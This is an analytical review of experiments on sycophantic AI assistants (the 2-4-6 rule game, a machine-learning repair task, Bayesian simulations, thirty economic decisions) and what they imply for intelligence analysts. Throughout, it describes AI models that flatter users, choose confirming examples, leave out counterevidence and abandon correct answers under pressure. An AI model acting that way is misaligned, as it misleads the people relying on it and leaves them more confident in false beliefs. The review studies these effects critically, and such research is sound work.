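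The average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions, but this probably doesn't conflict with the extra certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. A rise of 4 points in 100 corresponds to about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and Naveed and Fain could easily have missed an effect of that size with only about 50 people per version. They also used topics that were less divisive than gun control or abortion.

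In the second study, another 198 people each used one of the four versions to improve two emails: a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and a request for a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, then revised it after at least two rounds of feedback from the assistant, which had instructions not to write the email for them. Another AI model graded both drafts of each email from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback or which draft was final.

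Drafts improved by 0.3 points on average. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly agreeable version, but the final scores did not differ detectably between versions.

These results don't show that frank feedback is useless. Almost two thirds of the participants described their written English as advanced, and a competent writer has little to improve in a complaint about headphones. An intelligence assessment depends on the quality of its reasoning, so a critic has more flaws to find. The study also had no group that revised without AI, so some of the 0.3 points may have come from participants taking a second look at their drafts.

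### What it means that people prefer agreement

People might rate an agreeable AI more highly because they dislike being challenged, want praise, or mistake agreement for accuracy. These causes need different remedies, so it matters which of them the evidence supports.

The best-supported explanation is that people dislike being challenged. In the policy discussions, ratings fell when the assistant was more willing to disagree but stayed level when it was more agreeable than usual. Song (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found a similar pattern. People trusted chatbots that opposed their opinions significantly less than chatbots that reinforced them or gave a balanced view. The choices in the experiments on divisive issues also fit this explanation, because the alternative to the sycophantic chatbot was a disagreeable one. So does Cheng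 and colleagues' finding that people were more interested in reusing an agreeable AI, since they compared it with a critical one.

Praise seems to make conversations more enjoyable, but its effect on trust depends on whether the AI also shifts towards the user's opinion. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an AI that either moved towards their opinion or kept to a balanced view. They separately varied whether the AI gave compliments or kept a neutral tone. Compliments raised trust by giving people a stronger sense of talking to someone. Moving towards the person's opinion made the AI seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but lowered both when it also gave compliments. Sun and Wang suggest that praise and agreement together can look like a strategy, which makes people wary. Conlon and Schwardmann report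 that attitudes towards self-driving cars hardly changed. In their own experiment, they found that people were no more willing to reuse a more sycophantic model.

The neutral-tone result also shows that dislike of challenge is not the whole explanation, since people trusted the agreeing AI more even when the alternative was balanced rather than hostile. In the University of Florida summary *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun notes that people can often recognize excessive flattery, but that agreement in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. An assistant for analysts would probably have a neutral tone.

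The least settled of the three explanations is that people misjudge accuracy. The political experiments offer some support for it, since people rated a chatbot as unbiased when it leaned towards their own views. But none of these researchers gave people questions with known answers and asked them which assistant had been right. This explanation would be the most worrying for intelligence work, because professionals can learn to tolerate challenge and discount praise, but they can't correct for a slant they don't notice.

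If military users rated assistants as these civilians did, a headquarters that chose by user satisfaction would pick the ordinary version over the objective one, even though the ordinary version was 22 percentage points less accurate on the pressure test. It would have no reason to pick the strongly agreeable version, because the civilians liked it no better than the ordinary one.

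## Finding a hidden rule: rising confidence without progress

The political experiments could not test for overconfidence because their questions had no correct answers. Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle with a correct answer from a psychology experiment published in 1960, and had an AI supply the evidence. Of the experiments on agreeable AI, their experiment is the closest to an analyst's work, because participants formed a hypothesis, received new evidence and rated how likely the hypothesis was to be right.

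### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each. After every set, Wason told them whether it fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Most students first thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tested it with sets like 8-10-12. Wason said yes each time, because numbers that go up by two also increase. A student could have kept collecting such answers without learning that the guess was too narrow. Testing a set like 1-7-13 would have shown this, because it fits the true rule but doesn't go up by two.

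Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for the 22, and had tried far more sets that conflicted with their own ideas. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set the student wrote still fit that rule in more than half the cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words.

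Psychologists often cite this result as evidence of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) describe the students' habit as a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one expects the answer to be yes. People can do this without wanting to be proved right. It failed here because the true rule was broader than the students' rule, so every sequence that fit theirs also fit the true one. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed in "numbers that go up by two" could have tried 1-3-5, heard "no" and learned from a positive test that the guess was wrong.

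Klayman and Ha also show why the strategy often works outside the laboratory. Suppose that 10 of 100 large military exercises were cover for an attack, and that an officer's list of warning signs picks out 10 exercises, 6 of which were cover. If the officer checks the 10 exercises on the list, 4 of the checks will expose a mistake. If the officer checks the other 90, only 4 of the 90 checks will. A check is therefore nine times as likely to expose a mistake if the exercise is on the list.

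This works only if the officer sees all the results of the checks. An officer who asks an agreeable assistant for past exercises with the same warning signs might hear about the six that ended in attacks but not the four that didn't.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths model what happens when the source of the evidence knows the user's hypothesis. Their argument runs as follows:

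1. The user sees some initial data, *d*₀, and gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h*|*d*₀).
2. The user picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, and tells the AI about it. The more probable a hypothesis seems, the more likely the user is to pick it.
3. The AI supplies a new piece of data, *d*₁. An unbiased AI ignores *h*\* and samples from the process that really produces the data. A sycophantic AI samples from *p*(*d*|*h*\*), the data one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true.
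4. The user takes *d*₁ for an unbiased sample and applies Bayes' rule, so the new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to *p*(*d*₁|*h*) × *p*(*h*|*d*₀).

The user calculates probabilities the same way with either AI. With the unbiased AI, the hypothesis that best predicts the real process becomes more probable relative to the others as data accumulate. If the true hypothesis is among those the user considers, its probability approaches 1. With the sycophantic AI, the data fit *h*\* best because the AI generated them from *h*\*. If the user keeps naming the same hypothesis, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is true, even though the user has learned nothing about the real process since *d*₀.

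Suppose the true rule allows 40 sets of numbers and the user suspects a narrower rule that allows only 10 of them. The user starts at even odds between the two rules and assumes that every allowed set is equally likely to come up. The assistant then presents a set that fits the narrow rule. The chance of seeing that set is 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 40 under the true one, so it is four times as likely under the narrow rule. After three such examples, the odds favor the narrow rule by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the user is 98.5% sure of a false rule.

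The user's reasoning would be sound if nobody had selected the examples. Three sets drawn at random from those that fit the broad rule would all fit the narrow rule only 1 time in 64. The other 63 times, at least one set would break the narrow rule, which is enough to refute it. Intelligence rarely refutes a hypothesis outright. For example, the two earlier exercises with field hospitals would make an attack less likely without ruling it out.

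Batista and Griffiths also prove that sycophantic AI does not change the average belief of many such users. To illustrate with the same numbers, suppose 800 users start at even odds, and half name the narrow rule and half the broad one. The 400 who name the narrow rule all receive a set that fits it, and their belief in it rises to 80%. Of the 400 who name the broad rule, 100 happen to receive a set that also fits the narrow one, so their belief in the narrow rule rises to 80% too. The other 300 receive a counterexample, and their belief in the narrow rule drops to zero. With 500 users at 80% and 300 at zero, the average is still 50%. Everyone is more certain than before, but the group as a whole is no closer to the truth. An unbiased assistant would have drawn all 800 sets from the broad rule, and average belief in the narrow rule would have fallen to 20%.

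The average doesn't change because the assistant's examples appear exactly as often as the users' own beliefs predict. Such examples can move individuals up or down, but these movements cancel out.

This result depends on users naming each hypothesis in proportion to how probable they find it. If all 800 had named the narrow rule, each would have moved to 80% and the average would have moved away from the truth. A team whose members already share a favourite explanation may be closer to this case, which would make the theorem too optimistic for them.

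### What happened when people tried it

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to play a rule-discovery game with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. They changed Wason's task by making the true rule "all three numbers must be even" and having the AI choose the sets, so participants could not design their own tests.

In each of the game's three rounds, participants saw a set that fit the rule, stated their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone began with 2-4-6, so they saw only two more sets before their final answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the AI. For someone who guessed "increases by two", the confirming version might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14.

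| How the AI chose its sets | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the hypothesis | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that broke the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Its own choice, with instructions to praise and validate | 11.8% | shown only in a graph |
| Sets that fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

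People who used the ordinary assistant became more confident, but almost none of them found the rule. Those who saw random sets found it five times as often. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version of the assistant and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming version.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how overconfident people were. Confidence ratings can't fall below zero, so the random group must have started with an average of at least 56.8. The other groups had seen the same 2-4-6 and probably started at a similar level. If so, people with the ordinary assistant ended with an average confidence above 60%, although only 5.9% of them were right.

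### How firm the results are

The evidence for differences in confidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of the differences in discovery. The 5.7-point gap in discovery between the disconfirming and confirming versions was not statistically significant. The 8.2-point gap between the disconfirming version and the ordinary assistant was significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had preregistered. Each group had about 100 people, so a discovery rate of 5.9% means about six people. The 23.6-point gap between random sets and the ordinary assistant is far too large to be chance, though that comparison was not among the researchers' hypotheses.

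Sets chosen to break a hypothesis helped less than random ones, and an example from Batista and Griffiths suggests why. The set 2-8-14 refutes "increases by two" but still goes up in equal steps, so a person could swap one narrow rule for another. An assistant that always contradicts the officer might similarly lead the officer to drop the current theory without giving a fair picture of the evidence.

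Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary assistant behaved like the one instructed to confirm. But their equivalence test counted changes in confidence as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.3 points, twice the ordinary assistant's entire effect. Both versions raised confidence, and few people found the rule with either, but the data can't establish that the two effects were the same size.

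More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who had lost all confidence in their answer may have been especially likely or especially unlikely to leave. But even if everyone who left the random group had kept their initial confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

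The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to serious work. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes of work, and they had no stake in the answer and no other source to consult. They were not analysts, whose training might or might not protect them from confirmation bias. Batista and Griffiths note that deeply held political or social beliefs might be harder to shift, but that models might also be even more agreeable about them. The experiment does show that the effect can occur without flattery or a prior commitment. This fits the political chats, where one-sided facts hardened attitudes more than validation did.

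It is also unclear why the ordinary assistant chose confirming sets. It may have learned to please users, but Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples. Language models may also be poor at testing hypotheses in general. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models had to discover hidden rules about three numbers themselves, with up to 30 tests for each rule. The best success rate was 26%, and the paper attributes the failures to the models' own confirmation bias. An assistant with this bias could mislead an analyst even if its developers had eliminated flattery.

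### Misconceptions in a technical task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to professional work than a number game, which lasts minutes and has one answer. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two prediction models, each with four planted errors. One error was training data that contained ten times as many cases of one outcome as of the other. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. Each used an agreeable chatbot for one model and a corrective one for the other.

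Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one. The 4.8% was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied widely among students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant.

Before and after using the chatbot, the students also rated 12 statements about each task from certainly false to certainly true. The corrective chatbot weakened or reversed their mistaken beliefs, while the agreeable one left them largely intact. Neither chatbot significantly changed confidence in beliefs that were already right. The number of correct beliefs at the end did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the corrective one mainly brought students' confidence closer to the truth. The agreeable chatbot did harm here by not lowering confidence, whereas in the number game it raised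 confidence.

Bo and colleagues' records of the sessions help explain the poor repairs. Students included misconceptions in their questions about equally often with both chatbots and relied on the answers about equally often. But with the agreeable chatbot, they spent more of their time acting on bad advice. One student asked a mistaken question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several turns trying to make the code run.

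The size of the gap is a poor estimate of an ordinary assistant's effect. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the corrective one resembled a tutor with the answer key. The agreeable one often gave wrong advice, so the study measures more than the effect of selecting true facts. The researchers had also encouraged students to start from their own theories, because the chatbots behaved alike when students just asked what was wrong with the code.

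Only seven of the 24 students described a difference in how much the two chatbots agreed with them. Some thought their own questions had been worse in one session. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, whereas people in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions gave the less agreeable assistant lower ratings. The results may have differed because Bo and colleagues' corrective chatbot stayed friendly and could call an idea great before correcting it. If so, developers could make an assistant correct its users without making it unpopular, but 24 students are too few to establish this.

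Experience with AI seemed to help. The AI's agreement reduced the confidence-weighted accuracy of students' beliefs, measured on a scale from −100 to 100, by about 22 points among those who seldom used AI but by only about 4 points among heavy users. Heavy users were no better at noticing the sycophancy, however, so it is unclear what protected them.

### Whether users can correct for a selective source

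A user who knows exactly how a source selects its evidence can correct for it. In the example with 40 allowed sets, suppose the user knows that the assistant will always find a set that fits the narrow rule. Such a set is certain to appear under either rule, so it favours neither, and the user should stay at 50%. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, reaches a similar result in a different model. People who understand how weak evidence gets filtered out are not misled by what remains, while less sophisticated people end up with biased beliefs. Correcting for the selection removes the false confidence, but it doesn't give the user the counterexample.

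In practice, users don't know how often an assistant slants its answers to suit them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users in this position in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Each user starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In every round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. The chatbot then replies either impartially, by reporting one of the facts at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make it up. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

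This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic and the user suspected nothing, it happened in half the conversations, because the user became certain of whichever answer they had stated first. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the rate, but it still rose with sycophancy and was detectably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

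Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy except how often the chatbot used it, which the user had to infer from the replies. This helped a great deal, and users could detect a very sycophantic chatbot. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, informed users still became sure of a falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. True facts misled these users more often than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect when every fact is true. This matters for an analyst whose assistant cites only genuine documents, since checking the citations would not reveal what the assistant had left out.

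The risk to informed users in the simulation was small. A well-calibrated person who is 99% sure is wrong about 1% of the time, and these users were close to that. They also had nobody else to consult, which made their conditions harsher than those in most offices.

Real conversations provide some evidence of the same feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people with delusional beliefs, many of whom thought the chatbot was sentient. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fit the messages much better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. But these people are a very unusual group, and logs can't establish cause as an experiment can, so we can infer little from them about how often an ordinary user would be affected.

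Real people are less consistent than the simulated ones. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which people estimated a number from a selected sample of signals. Most either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it completely. If analysts split the same way, two of them could read the same AI summary and reach very different estimates.

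A warning may not be enough to move people from one group to the other. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that labels warning of sycophancy did not change the AI's influence in political discussions or personal conflicts. One explanation it offers is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people complete survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Mistakes in a person's own ranking carried over into the AI's advice and made the final answer worse. After people were trained in how to prompt the assistant, it copied their wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still affected its advice.

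Users can also avoid telling the assistant their hypothesis. In Batista and Griffiths' model, an AI that doesn't know *h*\* can't sample from it. In *Ask don't tell*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found that how users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is. The officer could ask what the army brought to its last five autumn exercises, and how each one ended, without mentioning an attack. The assistant might still guess the officer's suspicion from the question, but it would have less to agree with.

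## Thirty economic decisions: agreeable advice that moderated choices

People who ask an AI about a decision often tell it which way they are leaning. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the opening message stated the person's leaning and the AI mostly argued for it, yet people's choices became more moderate. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable AI pushes people further towards what they already favour. The experiment is large and preregistered, covers many kinds of decision and compares AI advice with no AI.

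### The design

In March 2026, 1,510 adults in the United States each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The researchers took the set from an earlier study by the economist Benjamin Enke and colleagues, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the choice could affect someone's bonus payment.

Seven tasks had a correct answer. In one, a red bag holds 60% red marbles and a blue bag holds 40%. Somebody picks one of the bags, with the blue bag twice as likely to be picked, and draws a red marble from it. The participant estimates the chance that the marble came from the red bag. The odds start at 2 to 1 for the blue bag, but drawing a red marble is 1.5 times as likely from the red bag, so the odds become 2 to 1.5 and the answer is 43%.

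The other 23 tasks depended on preferences, opinions or guesses about other people. Participants decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, for example, or forecast what $100 in the American stock market would be worth after three years.

After reading a task, people clicked one of two buttons to show their initial leaning, such as "probably the red bag". The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Everyone experienced all three over their ten tasks. The chats lasted about three minutes and used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Both the ordinary and the more sycophantic AI had instructions to be friendly and brief, but the latter had one extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The AI's only information about the task was what the participant typed. People then made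 their final choice and rated how certain they were.

### How the polarization measure works

Polarization here is the gap between the average final choices of people who first leaned in opposite directions. In an invented example, officers read the same reports about the autumn exercise and estimate the chance of an attack. Half initially lean towards expecting an attack, and half towards expecting only an exercise.

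| Advice | Leaned towards attack | Leaned towards exercise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Moderating AI | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Entrenching AI | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Alarmist AI | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

The moderating AI lowers the first group's average by 2 points and raises the second's by 2, so polarization falls by 4 points. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, this is a drop of 0.2 standard deviations, close to what the researchers found.

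The measure would miss the effect of the alarmist AI, which raises everyone's estimate by 15 points and leaves the gap unchanged. Shifts in a common direction occurred in the policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain, where the objective version of the assistant moved ratings about a third of a point towards disagreement with the proposed policies, compared with the ordinary version. Estimates can also become less polarized without becoming more accurate. If an attack is coming, the officers who lowered their estimate from 60% to 58% became less accurate.

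### Sycophantic replies, moderate choices

The researchers listed 201 considerations that bear on the tasks and had a language model record which ones the AI raised. They report that the ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. This figure is about twice the actual gap, because it adds the gaps for the two directions a person could lean. The AI raised about 40% of the supporting considerations and 26% of the opposing ones, according to the coefficients in their regression. That is still clearly sycophantic, and it fits their separate finding that 62% of the considerations in an average conversation were supportive.

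By the same calculation, the more sycophantic version mentioned about 45% of the supporting considerations and 15% of the opposing ones. The extra sentence mainly removed opposing considerations.

The table shows the difference between each version and no chat, in standard deviations. All rows except the first adjust for differences between people and tasks, and the same adjustment barely changes the first.

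| Outcome | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between final choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap in confidence about which side is right | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Size of error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

Without AI, the gap between final choices was about 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary AI closed roughly a fifth of it. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, ten of them significantly by a lenient test. By the same test, it widened significantly only for the price people would pay for coffee, and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be chance.

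The size of the narrowing depends partly on three tasks with only two options. Someone who would have chosen the option they leaned towards can only move away from it, so even random changes of mind would shrink the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

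On average, the more sycophantic AI left choices about where they would have been without a chat. The margin of error makes an average polarizing effect of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. The results differed between the two underlying models. With GPT-4o, the more sycophantic version narrowed the gap by 0.09, about half as much as the ordinary version. With the newer GPT-5.2, the ordinary version narrowed it by 0.24, and the one extra sentence eliminated this effect.

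Two of the published conversations illustrate the difference. Each participant had $3 and could contribute to a group fund, which grew by 20% before three people split it equally. Both leaned towards contributing little. The ordinary AI told one participant that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver but that the group would gain, and suggested contributing 40–50% as a compromise. That participant contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic AI told the other to trust their instincts, and they contributed nothing.

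### Whether people earned their added confidence

On the tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary AI became more certain and made smaller errors, so at least some of their added confidence accompanied a real improvement. The figures for certainty (0.14) and accuracy (0.12) are similar, but this doesn't show that calibration stayed the same, because the first is in units of stated certainty and the second is in units of error.

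Conlon and Schwardmann don't report how people's certainty compares with their success rates, so we can't tell whether AI made them more overconfident. Suppose that without AI, 30% of answers are close enough to count as right, and people are 60% certain on average. If AI raises these figures to 34% and 64%, people are more accurate and just as overconfident as before. If certainty rises to 70% instead, their overconfidence increases along with their accuracy.

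The researchers interpret the rise in certainty on the other 23 tasks as a sign that people found the advice informative. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, since encouragement alone can evidently make people more certain. The more sycophantic AI increased certainty on these tasks significantly more than the ordinary one did, even though it made fewer objections and its instructions added no information about the task.

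The more sycophantic AI also widened the gap in confidence about which side was right, but not the gap in choices. People chose much as they would have without AI but were surer that their side was right. If analysts reacted this way, they would report the same estimate with higher confidence. A commander reading the assessment might then treat the estimate as better supported than it was.

### Why sycophantic advice could still moderate

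The researchers think the advice moderated choices because its useful information had more effect than its agreement. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked points on the other side, so a single objection may influence them more than several supporting points they already knew. The researchers also suggest that mild validation makes people more receptive, and that people discount an AI's agreement as an employer discounts top grades from a school that gives them to everyone.

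The autumn exercise shows how the first of these could work. Suppose the officer has already considered the field hospitals, the fuel and the reservists, and puts the odds of an attack at 4 to 1, or 80%. The assistant repeats all three signs and adds that the army brought field hospitals to its last two exercises. The repeated signs shouldn't change the estimate. If the new fact halves the odds, the officer ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, even though three of the reply's four points supported the officer's view. In the earlier calculation, one-sided signs misled the officer because they were new.

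Several results support this account. People made fewer errors on the tasks that had correct answers. The gap narrowed by 0.36 standard deviations among people who had got a comprehension question wrong, and so had more to learn, and by 0.19 among the rest. This difference could be due to chance. The AI moderated choices less in tasks where it gave a larger share of supporting arguments. That share predicted the effect on choices better than flattery or open agreement did. This is consistent with the finding from the political chats that one-sided facts matter more than validation.

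The results count against two other explanations. If people had reacted against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic AI should have moderated choices more, but it did the opposite. Errors on the objective tasks also fell, which should not have happened if the AI had only made choices more random.

Extra thinking time is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in the no-chat group went straight to their decision, while the others spent about three more minutes on the task. The researchers point out that the content of the conversation affected the result and that choices didn't narrow more on tasks where people deliberated longer. Time is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it, because no group spent three minutes thinking alone.

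Another possibility is that the AI tends to recommend compromise. In three of the four published conversations with the ordinary AI, it raised a moderate option, such as putting 80% in savings and 20% in shares. Even without new information, such suggestions would move the views of people with opposite leanings closer together. They might also improve accuracy here, because the correct answers to all seven objective tasks lie between a quarter and three quarters of the way along the response scale. The researchers did not test this explanation. It matters for warning intelligence because a habit of compromise would make an estimate worse when the evidence justifies 95%.

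### What experts expected

Before publishing, the researchers described the experiment and all 30 tasks to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the ordinary AI would be sycophantic. But 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic AI would polarize choices, and only 10% expected it to moderate them at least as much as it did. Six experts predicted both that it would moderate choices and that sycophancy would work against this effect.

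Most of the experts surveyed expected harm from tasks like these, which answers the objection that nobody would. Specialists who knew the tasks and had good reasons for their forecasts usually got the direction wrong, so predictions for untested settings, including intelligence work, may call for caution.

### Other models and users' preferences

The result would matter less if the ordinary AI had been unusually balanced, so the researchers sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, every model gave more considerations supporting the stated leaning than opposing it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary AI, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic version. The models had shown no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

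This comparison covers only the first reply to a prewritten message, so it can't show how the models would respond to a user who keeps insisting. In Naveed and Fain's tests, an ordinary assistant abandoned many correct answers under that kind of pressure. The comparison also includes only models available by spring 2026.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic AI, which matters because user demand could lead companies to make their models more sycophantic. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers put this choice into effect for a random 1% of participants, so it had real consequences. The model participants had used affected their choice more than the added sycophancy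 did, as they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

These preferences are consistent with the policy discussions, in which people rated the agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one. Both results suggest that people want about as much agreement as ordinary assistants provide. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less sycophantic version, so their experiment gives no evidence that people would welcome one.

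People can also come to rely more on AI without wanting more flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Among those who used an agreeable AI, the gap narrowed between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask AI. The difference from users of a neutral AI was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood, rather than increased certainty, accounted for much of this change. Analysts might likewise consult an assistant instead of a colleague without wanting the assistant to agree more.

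Frequent users were not more vulnerable in the economic tasks. The ordinary AI narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. People who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI were affected about as much as those who did not, which suggests that being aware of it makes little difference.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies that found harm differ from this one in several ways at once.

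| Study | Agreeable AI compared with | Outcome | Prior view | Where the relevant facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices, accuracy, confidence | A leaning formed minutes earlier | Mostly the task description |
| Cheng and colleagues | Critical AI | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | A view of a quarrel, real or imagined | The story or the user's own account |
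| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets, ordinary AI, disagreeing AI | Attitudes and certainty | A political opinion | The user and the AI |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random or disconfirming examples | Finding the rule, confidence | A guess formed during the game | Examples chosen by the AI |

The comparison condition probably explains much of the conflict with the experiments on personal quarrels, which measured the agreeable AI against a critic.

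It does not explain the conflict with the political experiments, which used a chat about pets as a control. But the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The sycophantic chatbot in the political experiments was instructed to validate the user, so its closest counterpart is the more sycophantic AI in the economic tasks. Both raised people's confidence in their own side, and neither study found that ordinary chatbots made people more extreme. However, the sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes slightly more extreme, and its counterpart did not have this effect on economic choices.

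The distinction between choices and beliefs may explain some of the remaining difference. A person can become surer that saving is wise without saving more. A study that recorded only choices would have missed the rise in confidence that the more sycophantic AI produced. Both matter to a military staff, because analysts state their beliefs in intelligence assessments and commanders make choices when they give orders.

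Advice may also moderate people more easily when their view is new. No one's reputation depended on the red bag in the economic tasks, whereas someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years has reasons to resist an objection and welcome support. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or self-image is at stake. Their moral tasks, such as giving money to a stranger, offer only limited reassurance, because the gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the 0.16 in the other tasks. None of the four studies varied the strength of people's prior views while keeping the advice the same, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

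Access to correct information best explains the contrast with the number game. In one economic task, people estimated a tax bill with the tax rates in front of them. An AI that favoured their leaning helped them reason about those rates, and it could stress one bracket but not hide the others. In the number game, the AI chose the examples, and people could not see the ones it left out. The game also had no group without AI, so it can't show that people would have done better alone.

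### What an average over thirty tasks can hide

The average effect was −0.22, but the AI could still have done harm in some tasks. Each task had only about 170 people per condition, so the margin of error for a single task is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment could easily have missed a polarizing effect of 0.2 in any one task.

The average can also hide effects on individuals. If AI advice makes nine officers' judgments slightly more moderate but convinces a tenth that a false alarm is real, the group may still look more moderate. That may be acceptable for coffee prices, where one person's mistake does little harm, but in a warning centre the tenth officer may be the one on duty.

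The average also gives each task roughly equal weight, which is sensible for studying economic decisions in general. But an intelligence team has its own mix of questions, and whether the result applies to the team depends on how many of its questions resemble the tasks in which the AI had something useful to add.

### Military judgments with less for the AI to add

Some military questions resemble these tasks. In one task, 25 people guess that a bucket weighs 30 pounds on average, another 75 guess 70 pounds, and the participant must combine the two reports. The answer is 60 pounds, because the second report averages three times as many guesses. An analyst faces a similar problem when two sources give different troop numbers and one has made three times as many sightings. An assistant could also calculate how far a brigade can travel on its fuel, or how often past exercises of similar size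 preceded an attack. Even a sycophantic assistant might correct an analyst's mistake on such questions, though this is an inference from civilians doing paid tasks online.

The decisive evidence about a foreign government's intentions, by contrast, may be secret, or the government may not have decided yet. An assistant that knows only what the officer types can repeat the signs the officer described and add general points, such as that exercises are far more common than attacks. This reminder helps an officer who has forgotten it, but an experienced officer probably hasn't. With little new information to offset the assistant's agreement, the result could be closer to that of the more sycophantic AI, with the officer keeping the same estimate but becoming more confident in it.

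New weapons and new leaders pose a similar problem because the assistant has few past cases to draw on. Deception is a worse problem because a government that disguises an attack as an exercise will try to fill the public record with signs of an exercise. If an officer rightly suspects an attack, an assistant that draws on that record could raise well-sourced objections based on evidence the adversary planted. This advice would moderate the officer's view and make it less accurate.

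If the assistant had access to classified files, it could find the reports on the two earlier exercises and supply the kind of neglected fact that may have moderated choices in the economic tasks. But it would also decide which reports the officer sees, which would put the officer in the same position as the players of the number game.

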